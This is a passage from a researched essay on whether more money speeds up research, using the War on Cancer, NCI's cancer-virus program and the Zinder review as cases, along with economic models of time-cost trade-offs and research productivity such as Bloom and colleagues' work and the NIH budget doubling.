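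The Society set its next goal differently. It estimated how far cancer deaths would fall if the whole population did as well as college graduates, who smoke less and have better access to care, and arrived at a 40 percent reduction by 2035 (American Cancer Society, 2019). The graduates' lower death rate shows that the goal is possible with existing medicine, but not that anyone can give the rest of the population the same advantages in twenty years. Reaching the goal requires a decline of about 2.5 percent a year, and the actual decline has been about 1.5 percent.

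The Cancer Moonshot has the same problem with a later deadline. Joe Biden led the original program as vice president in 2016, when Congress gave it $1.8 billion over seven years. In February 2022, as president, he relaunched it with the goal of cutting the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half within 25 years. The special funding ended in 2023, and the White House effort ended with Biden's presidency in January 2025. Siegel and colleagues warn that proposed federal cuts to cancer research and health insurance threaten further progress.

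To halve the cancer death rate by 2047, the country needs an average decline of about 2.7 percent a year. In 2023, Meredith Shiels and colleagues at NCI found that the decline had sped up to 2.3 percent a year between 2016 and 2019, which would have brought the goal within reach. Siegel and colleagues, with data through 2023, find no such acceleration and put the decline at a steady 1.5 percent a year since 2001. At that pace, the death rate in 2047 would be a little less than a third below its 2022 level.

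## Why did more money not bring a cancer cure on schedule?

Cancer research, unlike fusion research, received most of the money its managers asked for. For fiscal 1975, NCI requested $750 million, the full amount in a bill to renew the National Cancer Act. The White House budget office cut this to $600 million, according to *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* (The Cancer Letter, March 1974). Congress then provided $690 million, 92 percent of the request. A shortage of money can't explain much of the delay in those years, so critics of the program have instead blamed ignorance of how cancer works, a premature bet on viruses, and neglect of prevention.

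### What biologists knew in 1971

In 1971 biologists could name many causes of cancer but did not know what those causes did inside a cell. They knew that tobacco smoke, coal tar, asbestos and radiation caused cancer in people, and that several viruses caused it in animals. Cancer cells passed their abnormal growth on to their daughter cells, so something heritable had changed, and pathologists often saw broken or extra chromosomes in tumors. But nobody had identified a human gene that causes cancer when altered. Nobody could have searched for one directly, because biologists learned to cut and copy chosen pieces of DNA only in 1972 and 1973, and to sequence DNA efficiently only in 1977.

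Researchers later found two main kinds of cancer gene. One kind, the oncogene, is an altered form of a normal gene that triggers cell division. The normal gene is active only when the cell receives the right signals, while the oncogene is active all the time. In 1982, several laboratories compared an oncogene from a human bladder cancer with its normal counterpart and found that they differed by a single letter of DNA.

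Tumor suppressor genes restrain cell growth, and a cell usually has to lose both copies of one before the restraint fails. Alfred Knudson inferred this in 1971 from the ages at which children developed retinoblastoma, a tumor of the eye. Children with the inherited form got it earlier and often in both eyes, as if they had been born with one of two necessary mutations. Researchers isolated the retinoblastoma gene in 1986. Researchers did not recognize p53, which is damaged in about half of human cancers, as a tumor suppressor until 1989.

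These discoveries also explained why a single cure was unlikely. Two tumors in the same organ can have different damaged genes and respond to different drugs. About one breast cancer in five has extra copies of the HER2 gene, and the drug trastuzumab, approved in 1998, blocks the protein this gene makes. Suppose the drug shrinks half of the tumors with extra copies and none of the others. A doctor in 1971 who tested it on all breast cancer patients would have seen a response in one patient in ten, and might well have dropped it.

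NCI spent heavily on the missing knowledge. By June 1974 it was giving more to basic science than it had spent on its entire program in 1970, according to The Cancer Letter (1974). Even so, researchers did not find the main cancer genes until the 1980s, partly because the tools came from other fields. The enzymes that biologists use to cut DNA, for example, came from research on how bacteria defend themselves against viruses, which no sensible planner in 1971 would have listed as an urgent cancer project.

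### Why tumors come back

A tumor about a centimeter across contains around 10⁹ cells. Suppose that one cell in every 10⁷ happens to have a mutation that protects it from a certain drug. The number of resistant cells before the patient takes the first dose is then

10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ = 100

If the drug kills all but the 100 resistant cells, the tumor disappears from scans and the patient seems cured. But the survivors keep dividing. They need about 23 doublings to rebuild a tumor of 10⁹ cells, which takes almost two years if they double once a month. The new tumor consists of their descendants, so the same drug no longer works.

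A second drug makes it much less likely that a tumor contains a cell that can survive treatment. If resistance to the second drug is equally rare and arises independently, one cell in 10¹⁴ resists both, so only about one tumor of this size in 100,000 contains such a cell. For a patient with 10¹² cancer cells, roughly a kilogram of tumor, the chance rises to about one in 100. Real tumors are harder to treat than this arithmetic suggests. One mutation can protect a cell from several drugs, for instance by helping the cell pump them out, and other cells survive because the drugs never reach them.

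Biologists already understood how resistance arises in 1971. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück had shown in 1943 that bacteria acquire resistance by chance, before they are exposed to the virus that kills the rest. In 1952 Lloyd Law found the same pattern in mouse leukemia cells treated with a drug. But doctors did not know which mutations protected which tumors, so they did not know which drugs to combine.

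### Cures found by trial

Doctors who treated childhood leukemia made a lot of progress with the principle alone. In 1947 Sidney Farber, who had noticed that folic acid seemed to speed up the disease, began giving children drugs that interfered with the vitamin. Some of the children went into remission, then relapsed within months. Over the next decade other drugs brought remissions that were just as short.

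In 1962 Emil Frei and Emil Freireich at NCI began giving children with leukemia four drugs at once. The drugs attacked the disease in different ways and had mostly different side effects, so children could tolerate substantial doses of each. Remissions lasted longer, but the leukemia often returned in the brain, which the drugs barely reached. Donald Pinkel and his colleagues at St. Jude hospital in Memphis added radiation to the head and injections into the spinal fluid. In a trial that began in 1967, they cured about half the children.

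Doctors learned to cure leukemia without knowing of a single gene that drives it, so curing a cancer doesn't always require understanding its cause. Mary Lasker was right about that when she argued for more drug trials, but she wrongly assumed that other cancers would respond in the same way. Leukemia doctors could count cancer cells in a sample of blood or bone marrow and learn within weeks whether a combination of drugs was working. Leukemia cells also happened to be easy to kill with drugs. Most adult tumors are less sensitive, and doctors often had to wait years to see whether a treatment extended life.

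Trial and error also depended on chance. Cisplatin, which now cures most advanced testicular cancer, came from a 1965 experiment. Barnett Rosenberg passed an electric current through bacteria and found that platinum from his electrodes stopped the bacteria from dividing. NCI had been screening chemicals for anticancer effects since 1955. The journalist Nicholas Wade (1971) wrote in *Special Virus Cancer Program*, an article for *Science*, that NCI had spent some $330 million on this work and had failed to discover many of the more useful drugs.

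### The bet on a cancer virus

NCI's most ambitious attempt to speed up cancer research was a search for a human cancer virus. *A Contagious Cause* (Scheffler, 2019) puts NCI's spending on cancer virus research at more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars over fifteen years, more than the Human Genome Project cost. Most accounts attribute all of that spending to the Special Virus Cancer Program, but the program probably accounted for only part of it. Its fiscal 1972 budget was $49 million, or nearly $290 million in 2017 dollars, and fifteen years at that level would total about $4.3 billion.

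There was some evidence that viruses could cause cancer. In the early 1950s Ludwik Gross gave mice leukemia by injecting them with extracts that contained a virus but no cells, and other researchers soon found more such viruses. The polio vaccine of 1955 had arrived sooner than most experts predicted, and virologists who had worked on it needed a new problem. In 1958 Congress gave NCI an extra $1 million for virus research, according to *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* by Carl Baker, who helped plan the program and later directed NCI.

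Public alarm also helped build support for research on cancer viruses. In the early 1960s, eight children at a parish school in Niles, Illinois, died of leukemia within about a year, and doctors diagnosed five more. A federal investigator blamed "an unidentified infectious agent". NCI started the Special Virus Leukemia Program in 1964 with $10 million, and in 1969 expanded its name to cover all cancers.

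At that point nobody had proved that any virus caused cancer in people. Scheffler told the Cancer History Project that people could not even agree such viruses existed, and that he had looked for the discovery or scientific agreement that persuaded NCI to spend so much but found none.

Baker argued that cancer was too urgent for NCI to wait for proof. At meetings he would count how many people had died of it in the last few minutes. He wanted NCI to prepare for every stage at once, from finding the virus to mass-producing a vaccine. His staff borrowed planning methods from the defense industry and drew charts of the whole sequence. This approach would have saved years if there had been a suitable virus to find, but without one the preparation for a vaccine would be wasted, however well NCI had managed it.

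The planners relied on contracts because they wanted researchers to follow the plan. Under a contract, the agency decides what work it wants and pays someone to do it, whereas a grant funds a project that a scientist proposes and outside scientists judge. By late 1971 the program had about 120 contracts, and Wade found that very few people controlled them. Robert Huebner, one of three branch chiefs, had a nine-member panel to review his contracts. Five members held contracts from Huebner, one held a contract from another branch, and two worked for NCI. A member who voted against a contract had to justify the vote in writing, while an abstention counted with the majority.

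Wade's article appeared the day after Nixon signed the National Cancer Act. Nearly all the scientists he interviewed outside the program's management asked not to be named, many because they feared losing funds. One said that grants could have paid for the same results at a sixth to a tenth of the cost. That estimate is hard to check, and the critics were competing for the same money. But the fear of retaliation was also a problem, because the program needed people who would say when a result was wrong.

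The program produced several wrong results. In 1971, scientists on its contracts announced three candidates for a human cancer virus. Huebner's side of the program quickly concluded that the first, from Houston, was a mouse virus that had contaminated the cells, though later tests made this less certain. The second came from human tumor cells grown in cats, and rivals called it a cat virus. Scientists under another branch of the program announced the third in direct response to the second. In February 1975, The Cancer Letter's *NCI To Slow New Center Development To Assure Funding For Existing Commitments* (1975) carried a headline that NCI was "convinced" it had isolated a human cancer virus. The virus was probably one from Robert Gallo's laboratory at NCI, which other researchers traced to contamination with monkey and ape viruses.

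### The Zinder report

Complaints about the program led NCI's advisory board to set up a review in 1973. James Watson, who had shared the Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, sat on the board and had called for more support for molecular biology. He suggested that Norton Zinder, a geneticist at Rockefeller University, lead the review.

In March 1974, Zinder's nine-member committee reported that the program's procedures were "full of conflicts of interest", that contract reviewers usually held generous contracts themselves, and that almost automatic renewals partly explained the poor quality of some research. In fiscal 1972 the program had distributed $42 million through 131 contracts, about $320,000 each on average. NIH had spent $120 million on 2,000 virology grants, an average of $60,000. The committee wanted NCI to end all existing contracts over three years, open the program to new applicants,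 and give outside scientists a majority on the review panels.

The Zinder committee objected to who controlled the money for the virus hunt and how they spent it. But it called the scientific case for studying viruses in human cancer "well founded", thought a viral cause was probable for some cancers, and considered the amount of money appropriate. It did not say the virus hunt was a bad idea, though people often cite its report as proof that it was.

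Other scientists' views on contracts depended heavily on how their own work was funded. In a survey that Scheffler cites, 76 percent of researchers on grants wanted a major shift away from contracts, compared with 28 percent of those on contracts. Howard Skipper, a chemotherapy expert on the board's follow-up committee, complained that Zinder's group had not looked in depth at the program's scientific progress, which he thought was the critical issue.

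The report had little immediate effect. NCI never officially published it, and the follow-up committee did not endorse reducing the number of contracts. Contract spending on cancer viruses reached its highest level in 1974 and did not start to fall until several years later. The program closed in 1978 without identifying a human cancer virus.

The program ran for fourteen years, the last four of them after a critical review. It lasted that long partly because its premise was very hard to disprove. When a candidate virus turned out to be contamination, the planners could say that the real one had yet to be found. A stated test, such as a requirement that an independent laboratory confirm a human cancer virus by 1970, would have given NCI a reason to reconsider much sooner.

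### What the virus program produced

The program's defenders usually point to its by-products, starting with reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction. Howard Temin and David Baltimore discovered it independently in 1970 in RNA viruses that cause tumors in animals. The discovery explained how such a virus could become a permanent part of a cell's genes. According to Wade, the program was not funding either man at the time, though it had supplied Baltimore with virus.

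The program did more for the research that followed. It supplied $4.5 million worth of virus to scientists studying the enzyme, and its officials claimed that grants would have taken ten years to produce the same results. One prominent researcher in the field disagreed, telling Wade that the free virus had led to a lot of "terrible work". Investigator-led research therefore deserves the credit for the discovery, and the program deserves some of the credit for how quickly research moved afterward.

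In 1969 Huebner and his colleague George Todaro proposed that all cells inherit cancer-causing genes, or oncogenes, from ancient viruses, and that chemicals or radiation cause cancer by switching these genes on. They were right that ordinary cells contain genes that can cause cancer, but wrong that those genes came from viruses.

In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues in San Francisco traced the origin of src, the gene that lets a chicken virus cause tumors. They used reverse transcriptase to make radioactive DNA copies of the virus's genes, then removed every piece that matched a harmless strain without src. The remaining pieces stuck to DNA from healthy chickens and other birds, so the birds already had a version of the gene. The gene was similar across species, which suggested that it was old and useful to the birds and that the virus had picked it up from a chicken.

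Scheffler and Aviles argue in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (2022) that NCI's program led directly to the oncogene theory, which replaced the program's own premise. The program had paid for the viruses, cell lines and antibodies needed for the experiments, and its internal setbacks pushed researchers toward the cell's own genes. Scheffler told MIT News (*In cancer research, a winding road to discovery*) that the program had "invented a new idea of how cancer is caused".

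This account seems right about the supplies but gives too much credit for the idea. Huebner and Todaro deserve credit for prompting researchers to look inside normal cells, but the San Francisco team had to reject an important part of their theory. Craig Thompson of Memorial Sloan Kettering said that nobody in 1971 would have expected such a discovery within ten years, and if he is right, NCI can't have funded the work with that discovery in mind.

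The program's most valuable by-product was its contribution to AIDS research. Doctors reported the first AIDS cases in June 1981. Only a year earlier, Gallo's laboratory had described the first known human retrovirus. Retroviruses are RNA viruses that use the enzyme reverse transcriptase. In early 1983, researchers at the Pasteur Institute in Paris who were looking for the cause of AIDS tested a patient's cells for this enzyme and found a new retrovirus. A blood test was in use by 1985. Without the research of the 1970s, finding the virus and developing the test would have taken much longer, and many more people would have caught the virus from transfusions.

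It is less clear how much of that research depended on the program. Baker quotes Stephen O'Brien, an NCI geneticist, who credited the "infusion of money" for researchers' ability to recognize the AIDS virus. But Temin and Baltimore would have found their enzyme anyway, and ordinary grants also paid for work on animal retroviruses. Abir-Am (2020), reviewing Scheffler's *A Contagious Cause*, describes his claims about AIDS and the Human Genome Project as "alluded to rather than developed". She adds that the money might have done more good in clinical research or in studies of environmental causes. Even so, Watson, once among the program's loudest critics, wrote in 1982 that the public's belief that it had failed was "unfair".

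### From a chromosome to a drug

Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukemia, shows how long it can take to get from an early clue to a treatment. The virus research also contributed to its development. One of the two genes involved in the disease, ABL, is named after a mouse leukemia virus that Herbert Abelson isolated at NCI around 1970.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1960 | Peter Nowell and David Hungerford find an unusually small chromosome in patients' leukemia cells |
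| 1973 | Janet Rowley shows that chromosomes 9 and 22 have exchanged pieces |
| 1982–1984 | Researchers find that the exchange joins ABL to another gene, BCR |
| 1990 | Researchers cause a similar leukemia in mice by adding the joined gene to their bone marrow |
| 1992 | Chemists at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy make imatinib |
| 1998 | Brian Druker and colleagues begin the first trial in patients |
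| 2001 | The US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug |

The joined gene makes an enzyme that constantly signals the cell to divide, and imatinib blocks that enzyme. In the first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients with early-stage disease who took an adequate dose.

Getting from the chromosome to the drug took 41 years: 30 to prove what the chromosome did, and 11 to make, test and approve a treatment. More money could probably have shortened the second period a little, since Druker spent several years urging the company to start a trial while its managers hesitated because so few people get this leukemia. It is harder to see how money could have helped in the 1960s. Rowley needed new stains that gave each chromosome a recognizable pattern of bands, and the next step required gene-isolation methods that did not exist until the 1970s.

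Most cancers are also harder to treat this way than early chronic myeloid leukemia, which depends on one altered enzyme that nearly all patients share. Patients whose leukemia was advanced often relapsed within months of starting imatinib. Many of their leukemia cells had mutations that kept the drug from binding to the enzyme.

### Was prevention neglected?

John Bailar's charge that NCI favored treatment over prevention is easiest to support with the example of smoking. In November 1973 NCI's advisory board passed a resolution about cigarettes and lung cancer and sent it to the White House, asking for publicity. Four months later The Cancer Letter reported that the White House had lost or overlooked it. The same issue, published ten years after the Surgeon General's report on smoking, advertised an NCI contract to expose rats to smoke from five types of cigarettes. In June 1974 the board's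 chairman was preparing to send Congress a resolution that blamed cigarettes for 70,000 deaths a year and called for legal limits on their hazards.

Researchers already knew that smoking causes lung cancer, so the delay in preventing it had little to do with biology. But the National Cancer Institute could not tax cigarettes or ban advertising, and a larger research budget would not have given it that power. Better prevention could not have met the 1976 date either, because lung cancer deaths fall slowly after people quit smoking.

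The virus program also counts against the charge, because it was an attempt at prevention. Some doctors opposed it because a vaccine would have done nothing for people who already had cancer. NCI spent a great deal on prevention, but much of the money went to a speculative method when a proven one was available.

The speculation about viruses was partly correct. Scheffler cites estimates that viruses cause nearly one in six cancers worldwide. Figures that high usually include cancers caused by a stomach bacterium, and viruses alone probably cause closer to one in ten. The most important of these viruses are the papillomaviruses, which cause cervical cancer, and the hepatitis viruses, which cause liver cancer. The program had concentrated on a different family, the retroviruses.

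In 1978, the year the program closed, NCI's new director asked a group of eminent scientists to assess the field. By Scheffler's account, Baltimore argued with Baruch Blumberg, who had discovered the hepatitis B virus, about whether a vaccine against it was worth pursuing. Baltimore thought researchers first had to understand how the infection led to cancer. Blumberg replied that people made vaccines without such knowledge all the time. Baltimore then said that even if a vaccine prevented every case of liver cancer in Africa, it would not meet their mandate to deal with cancer in the United States.

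Blumberg was right about the hepatitis B vaccine. The United States licensed one in 1981, before anyone had worked out how the virus causes cancer. Taiwan began vaccinating newborns in 1984, and within ten years the rate of liver cancer among its schoolchildren had fallen by about half.

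## How much faster does research go when money is added?

Nobody ran the fusion program or the War on Cancer twice with different budgets, so we can't be sure from their histories how much time extra money would have saved. Most economists who have compared large numbers of projects, companies and grants find that more money brings more results, but doubling the money brings much less than double the results. They disagree about how much less, and few have studied anything like the arrival of a single hoped-for breakthrough.

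### The price of finishing sooner

In 1962 the economists Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer, who studied weapons development, described a time-cost trade-off in which a manager can finish a project sooner by spending more, but each further month saved costs more than the last. Scherer (2011) explains why in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. Extra people add less and less to a task, and managers who overlap two steps have to start the second before they have all the results of the first. Managers who don't know which design will work can also save time by paying for several at once.

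Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) gathered data on the trade-off between time and cost for 29 product innovations and analyzed what determines its elasticity. The elasticity is the percentage by which cost rises when a project's duration falls by 1 percent. If it were 2, a company that wanted its product 10 percent sooner would pay roughly 20 percent more. Companies usually develop products from science they already know and can list most of the steps in advance, so these estimates are a better guide to building a tokamak's magnets than to finding out what causes a cancer.

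Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, worked out an example in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter and can test one or more prototypes, each of which costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 40 percent chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The air force tests its prototypes side by side, then finishes a good one if it has one.

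| Prototypes tested at once | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months |

The second prototype saves both time and money, because it makes an expensive final stage less likely. After that, each additional prototype costs more per month saved, rising from about $650,000 for the third to nearly $5 million for the fifth. The fighter takes at least 40 months to finish regardless of the number of prototypes, because even a good design needs 20 months of testing and 20 months of further development.

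General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. He was partly right, since a slow project pays salaries and running costs for longer. ERDA's fusion planners also expected their accelerated path to cost less in total than the slower ones. But Nelson compared only prototypes tested at the same time. Scherer points out that the air force could instead test them one after another and stop at the first good design. With up to three prototypes, this would cost $80.4 million on average, less than any option in the table, and take 65.7 months.

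Scherer had studied the choice between parallel and successive attempts more generally in a mathematical model, *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966). Suppose a laboratory can list 60 approaches to a problem, each costing $1,000 and each with a 5 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. If the laboratory tries all 60 at once, it finishes in one period and spends $60,000. If it tries 30 first, it needs the other 30 only when all of the first batch fail, which happens 21 percent of the time. The expected cost is then

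$30,000 + 0.21 × $30,000 ≈ $36,400

Spreading the attempts over 25 periods lowers the expected cost to about $20,000, so the fastest schedule costs three times as much. Scherer found that this ratio rises with the chance of success the sponsor wants, from 1.4 for a 50 percent chance to about 4.3 for a 99 percent chance. A sponsor who badly needs an answer by a certain date therefore pays the most for speed.

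In practice the premium may be higher, because researchers who try approaches one at a time can learn from the early failures. Scherer concluded that this strengthens the case for going slowly. But his model also assumes that the laboratory can list its approaches and that enough of them have a real chance of working. Nobody in 1971 could have listed a drug like imatinib, because nobody had identified the enzyme it blocks.

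### A formula for research speed

For whole fields of research, economists use what they call a research production function. A common form is

dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^φ

A is the level of knowledge or technology in the field, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers. θ is a constant for everything else that affects their productivity, such as the quality of their equipment. The exponent λ determines how much the speed depends on the number of researchers, and φ determines how much it depends on existing knowledge.

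The exponent λ measures parallel returns, or how much faster research goes with more researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research. If λ is 0.5, research goes only 1.41 times as fast, because 2^0.5 is 1.41. λ can be below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, wait for each other's results, and compete for the same equipment. Later hires may also be less able than earlier ones.

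The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. When φ is positive, each advance makes later ones easier, as the tools for cutting and reading DNA did for cancer research. When it is negative, later advances are harder because researchers have already solved the easier problems. When it is 0, the two effects cancel out.

Published estimates of both exponents vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists older estimates of the exponent on research effort, mostly based on patents, that range from 0.10 to 0.56. At those values, doubling the effort speeds up research by 7 to 47 percent. The low estimates are probably too pessimistic, because companies' research spending is hard to measure accurately, and errors in measuring a cause usually make its effect look smaller. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for this exponent,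 λ, which would mean a gain of 68 percent from doubling the effort.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes two meta-analyses, studies that combine the results of many others. One found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort, which means a λ well below 1. The other found weakly diminishing returns to existing knowledge, which suggests a positive φ somewhat below 1.

But some estimates of φ are far below zero. Figures in the working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) imply a φ of about 0.8 for computer chips, −2.4 for the American economy as a whole, and as low as −6.2 for corn yields. Economists therefore don't agree even on whether φ is positive or negative, partly because they measure knowledge in different ways, such as by patents, chip density or crop yields. A planner can't assume that a value from one field of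 research holds in another.

λ and φ are also hard to tell apart, because in most fields the number of researchers and the amount of knowledge have both risen for decades. If progress per researcher falls, the cause may be crowding, harder problems or both. Bloom and his coauthors calculated their figures as if λ were 1, so they attributed the whole decline to harder problems. Under the formula in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a λ of 0.75 would reduce the estimated difficulty effect by a quarter. The distinction matters a lot for a crash program, because a sudden increase in staff would achieve little if crowding caused the decline, but much more if the problems were hard yet easy to divide up.

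The power function is an assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also tries a version in which progress rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. In that version, going from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 would speed up research by only a third.

### Ten years of work with ten times the staff

A short example with invented numbers shows what λ means for a deadline. Suppose a field is ten years from its goal at its present size. Four of those years are serial work, steps that must follow one another, so adding people doesn't shorten them. The other six years are work that researchers can share out. If staff rises by a factor of k, and the effect of φ is ignored, the total time is

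4 + 6 / k^λ

With ten times the staff and a λ of 0.5, the shared work goes √10, or 3.16, times as fast. That cuts the shared work from six years to 1.9 and brings the total to 5.9 years.

| Staff | Years needed if λ = 0.5 | Years needed if λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 10 |
| 2 times | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| 10 times | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| 100 times | 4.6 | 4.2 |

No entry can go below four years, however many people the field hires. Automated AI researchers would lower this limit only if they also did the serial steps faster. Each further saving of time also costs more, as it did with Nelson's fighter. At a λ of 0.5, the field needs 9 times its present staff to finish in six years, 36 times to finish in five, and 144 times to finish in four and a half.

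The amount of serial work can matter more than λ. With ten times the staff and a λ of 0.5, the field would finish in 4.5 years if two of the ten years were serial, and in 7.3 years if six were. Cancer doctors who wanted to know whether a treatment improved five-year survival had to wait five years, and Livermore's scientists could find most of NIF's faults only after building the full-size laser. Planners rarely know the serial share in advance, because some steps depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

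The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that the new staff start on the first day and are immediately useful. If a field has to train them first, it should take several years before much of the speed-up begins.

### Progress per researcher

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the most thorough evidence that research gets harder. For each field, it divides a measure of progress by a measure of research effort. Companies now need more than 18 times as many researchers to double the density of a computer chip as they did in the early 1970s. The working paper estimates that research effort across the American economy has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed somewhat. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

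A field can still be a good place to spend money when progress per researcher is falling. Of the fields the economists measured, chips have the mildest diminishing returns. Progress per chip researcher fell quickly because better chips were worth so much that companies kept adding researchers. For chips and crops, the economists ask how many people it takes to produce the same percentage improvement each year, so progress per researcher can fall even while the absolute gains grow.

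Progress against cancer has to be measured differently, because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years rather than a steady percentage. Bloom and colleagues measured output as the years of life saved by each year's improvement, which they estimated from changes in five-year survival among patients aged 50 and over. They measured input by counting the cancer papers in PubMed, a database of medical research, and made a separate count of those that reported clinical trials. The figures below cover 1975 to 2006.

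| Research counted | Growth in yearly research | Fall in years of life saved per paper |
|---|---|---|
| All cancer, all papers | 3.5 times | by a factor of 1.2 |
| All cancer, clinical trials | 14.1 times | by a factor of 4.8 |
| Breast cancer, all papers | 5.9 times | by a factor of 8.2 |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 16.3 times | by a factor of 22.6 |

For cancer as a whole, the change in research productivity depends almost entirely on which papers one counts as research effort. Researchers were nearly as productive in 2006 as in 1975 if one counts all papers, but their productivity fell by almost four-fifths if one counts only papers on clinical trials. The yearly gain in years of life was about three times as large in 2006 as in 1975, though it was even larger around 1990.

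Between those dates, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell sharply. In 1985 each published trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 with just over one. Bloom and his coauthors suggest that ideas may get easier to find at first and harder later. For a young field, this pattern is more hopeful than the steady decline in research productivity for chips or crops.

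However, the cancer series has a serious weakness in its reliance on five-year survival, which can rise without anyone living longer if tests find cancers earlier or find cancers that would never have caused harm. The measured gains peaked around 1990, just as American doctors adopted the prostate cancer blood test, so the test may explain some of the peak and some of the later decline. Five-year survival also leaves out prevention, including the decline in smoking. A series based on mortality could look quite different.

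Drug approvals provide a check that doesn't depend on survival. Research effort by American drug companies grew about ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend until a rise at the end. Approvals per unit of effort fell by a factor of 5 over the period, and were down by a factor of 11 at their lowest point in 2007. Counting approvals gives a minor drug the same weight as a cure, so it may miss improvements in quality. But like the clinical-trial series, it shows that much more work went into each advance.

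### When Congress doubled the NIH budget

The closest thing to a modern experiment in suddenly increasing a research budget began in 1998. A bipartisan coalition in Congress wanted to double NIH's budget over ten years. The Clinton administration chose to do it in five, according to *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009). The budget rose from about $13.6 billion to about $27 billion by 2003. The Bush administration then held it roughly flat, so inflation began to reduce its value.

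Universities had expanded their laboratories during the boom and hired researchers who now needed grants. Freeman and Van Reenen found that scientists responded to the shortage by submitting more proposals, which further strained the reviewers. NIH funded about 30 percent of research project applications in 2003, but only about 20 percent in 2006.

A flat budget can cause this much trouble because each grant lasts several years. Suppose all grants run for four years at a constant annual amount, and the budget has been growing by 15 percent a year. In the last year of growth, about 30 percent of the budget goes to new grants. If the budget is flat the next year, new grants can only use the money freed by expiring grants, which is about 20 percent of the budget. Funding for new grants thus falls by a third in one year.

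Young scientists suffered most because they were the most likely to need a first grant. Freeman and Van Reenen concluded that surges followed by a slowdown have large adjustment costs, and recommended that governments raise research spending smoothly and help laboratories through gaps between grants. This advice is awkward for a crash program, because its sponsor wants a sudden surge. A program with a fixed end might decide that the surge is worth the later disruption. But a sponsor who misses the date will still need those researchers, and some of them will have left.

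*Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports no obvious surge of good research after the doubling. This is weaker evidence against the money than it seems, because nobody knows what biomedical researchers would have produced on a smaller budget, and a project that began in 1999 could easily take 15 years to affect patients. Critics of the National Cancer Act made much the same mistake in 1975, when they judged it after three and a half years. The doubling is much better evidence of how a sudden increase in funding affects researchers than of how much knowledge the money eventually bought.

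### Where the extra money goes

When research funding rises suddenly, some of the new money raises the pay of existing scientists instead of producing more research. This happens because most research spending goes to salaries, and a country can't train many more scientists within a year or two. Austan Goolsbee tested this with American survey data on wages in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). He found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that studies that ignored this effect may have overestimated the effectiveness of research spending by 30 to 50 percent.

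Suppose a sponsor doubles a field's budget and pay rises by 25 percent. The budget then buys 1.6 times as much research time. With a λ of 0.5, research goes about 26 percent faster, compared with 41 percent if pay had stayed the same. The higher wages can still help in the long run if they attract more students to the field, but those students will take years to arrive. When Bloom and his coauthors use spending to measure research effort, they avoid most of this problem by dividing it by the wages of skilled workers.

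A sponsor can also try to attract scientists from neighboring topics, as NIH does when it announces money for research on a specific disease, method or group of people. Funding agencies have long assumed that scientists will adjust their work to such offers, according to LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019). *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) tested this assumption by comparing the topics of these announcements with the earlier work of scientists who did or didn't apply. Scientists responded much more readily when the topic was close to what they already did.

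According to the abstract of his 2018 draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", required four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. If small moves cost this much, a sponsor who wants experts from a distant field should expect to pay far more or wait for new ones to train.

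Targeted research may still be worth the money. In the published version, Myers found that more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, and that this may more than make up for the cost of moving them. In the draft, Myers had called the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research "quite similar". Neither version supports the idea that mission research is inherently wasteful, but neither covers a move as large as the one NCI wanted when it asked virologists to find the cause of human cancer.

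Research funded for one disease often helps with another. NIH panels rank applications within a scientific specialty, and NIH's institutes then fund them largely by rank, so an application can win money partly because the others its panel ranked that round were weak. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat, used this luck to compare research areas that received more money with similar areas that received less. An extra $10 million for an area led to between two and three additional patents by drug and biotechnology companies, and about half of the resulting patents concerned a different disease from the one NIH had funded.

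This is some of the best evidence that public research money causes later inventions, because the differences in funding between areas came partly from luck rather than promise. It also shows that research is hard to aim. A sponsor who cares about health in general can count all of those patents as a return, but about half of them don't help a sponsor who wants a cure for one disease by a certain year. Similarly, the cancer virus program's contribution to AIDS research didn't help anyone who had wanted a cancer vaccine.

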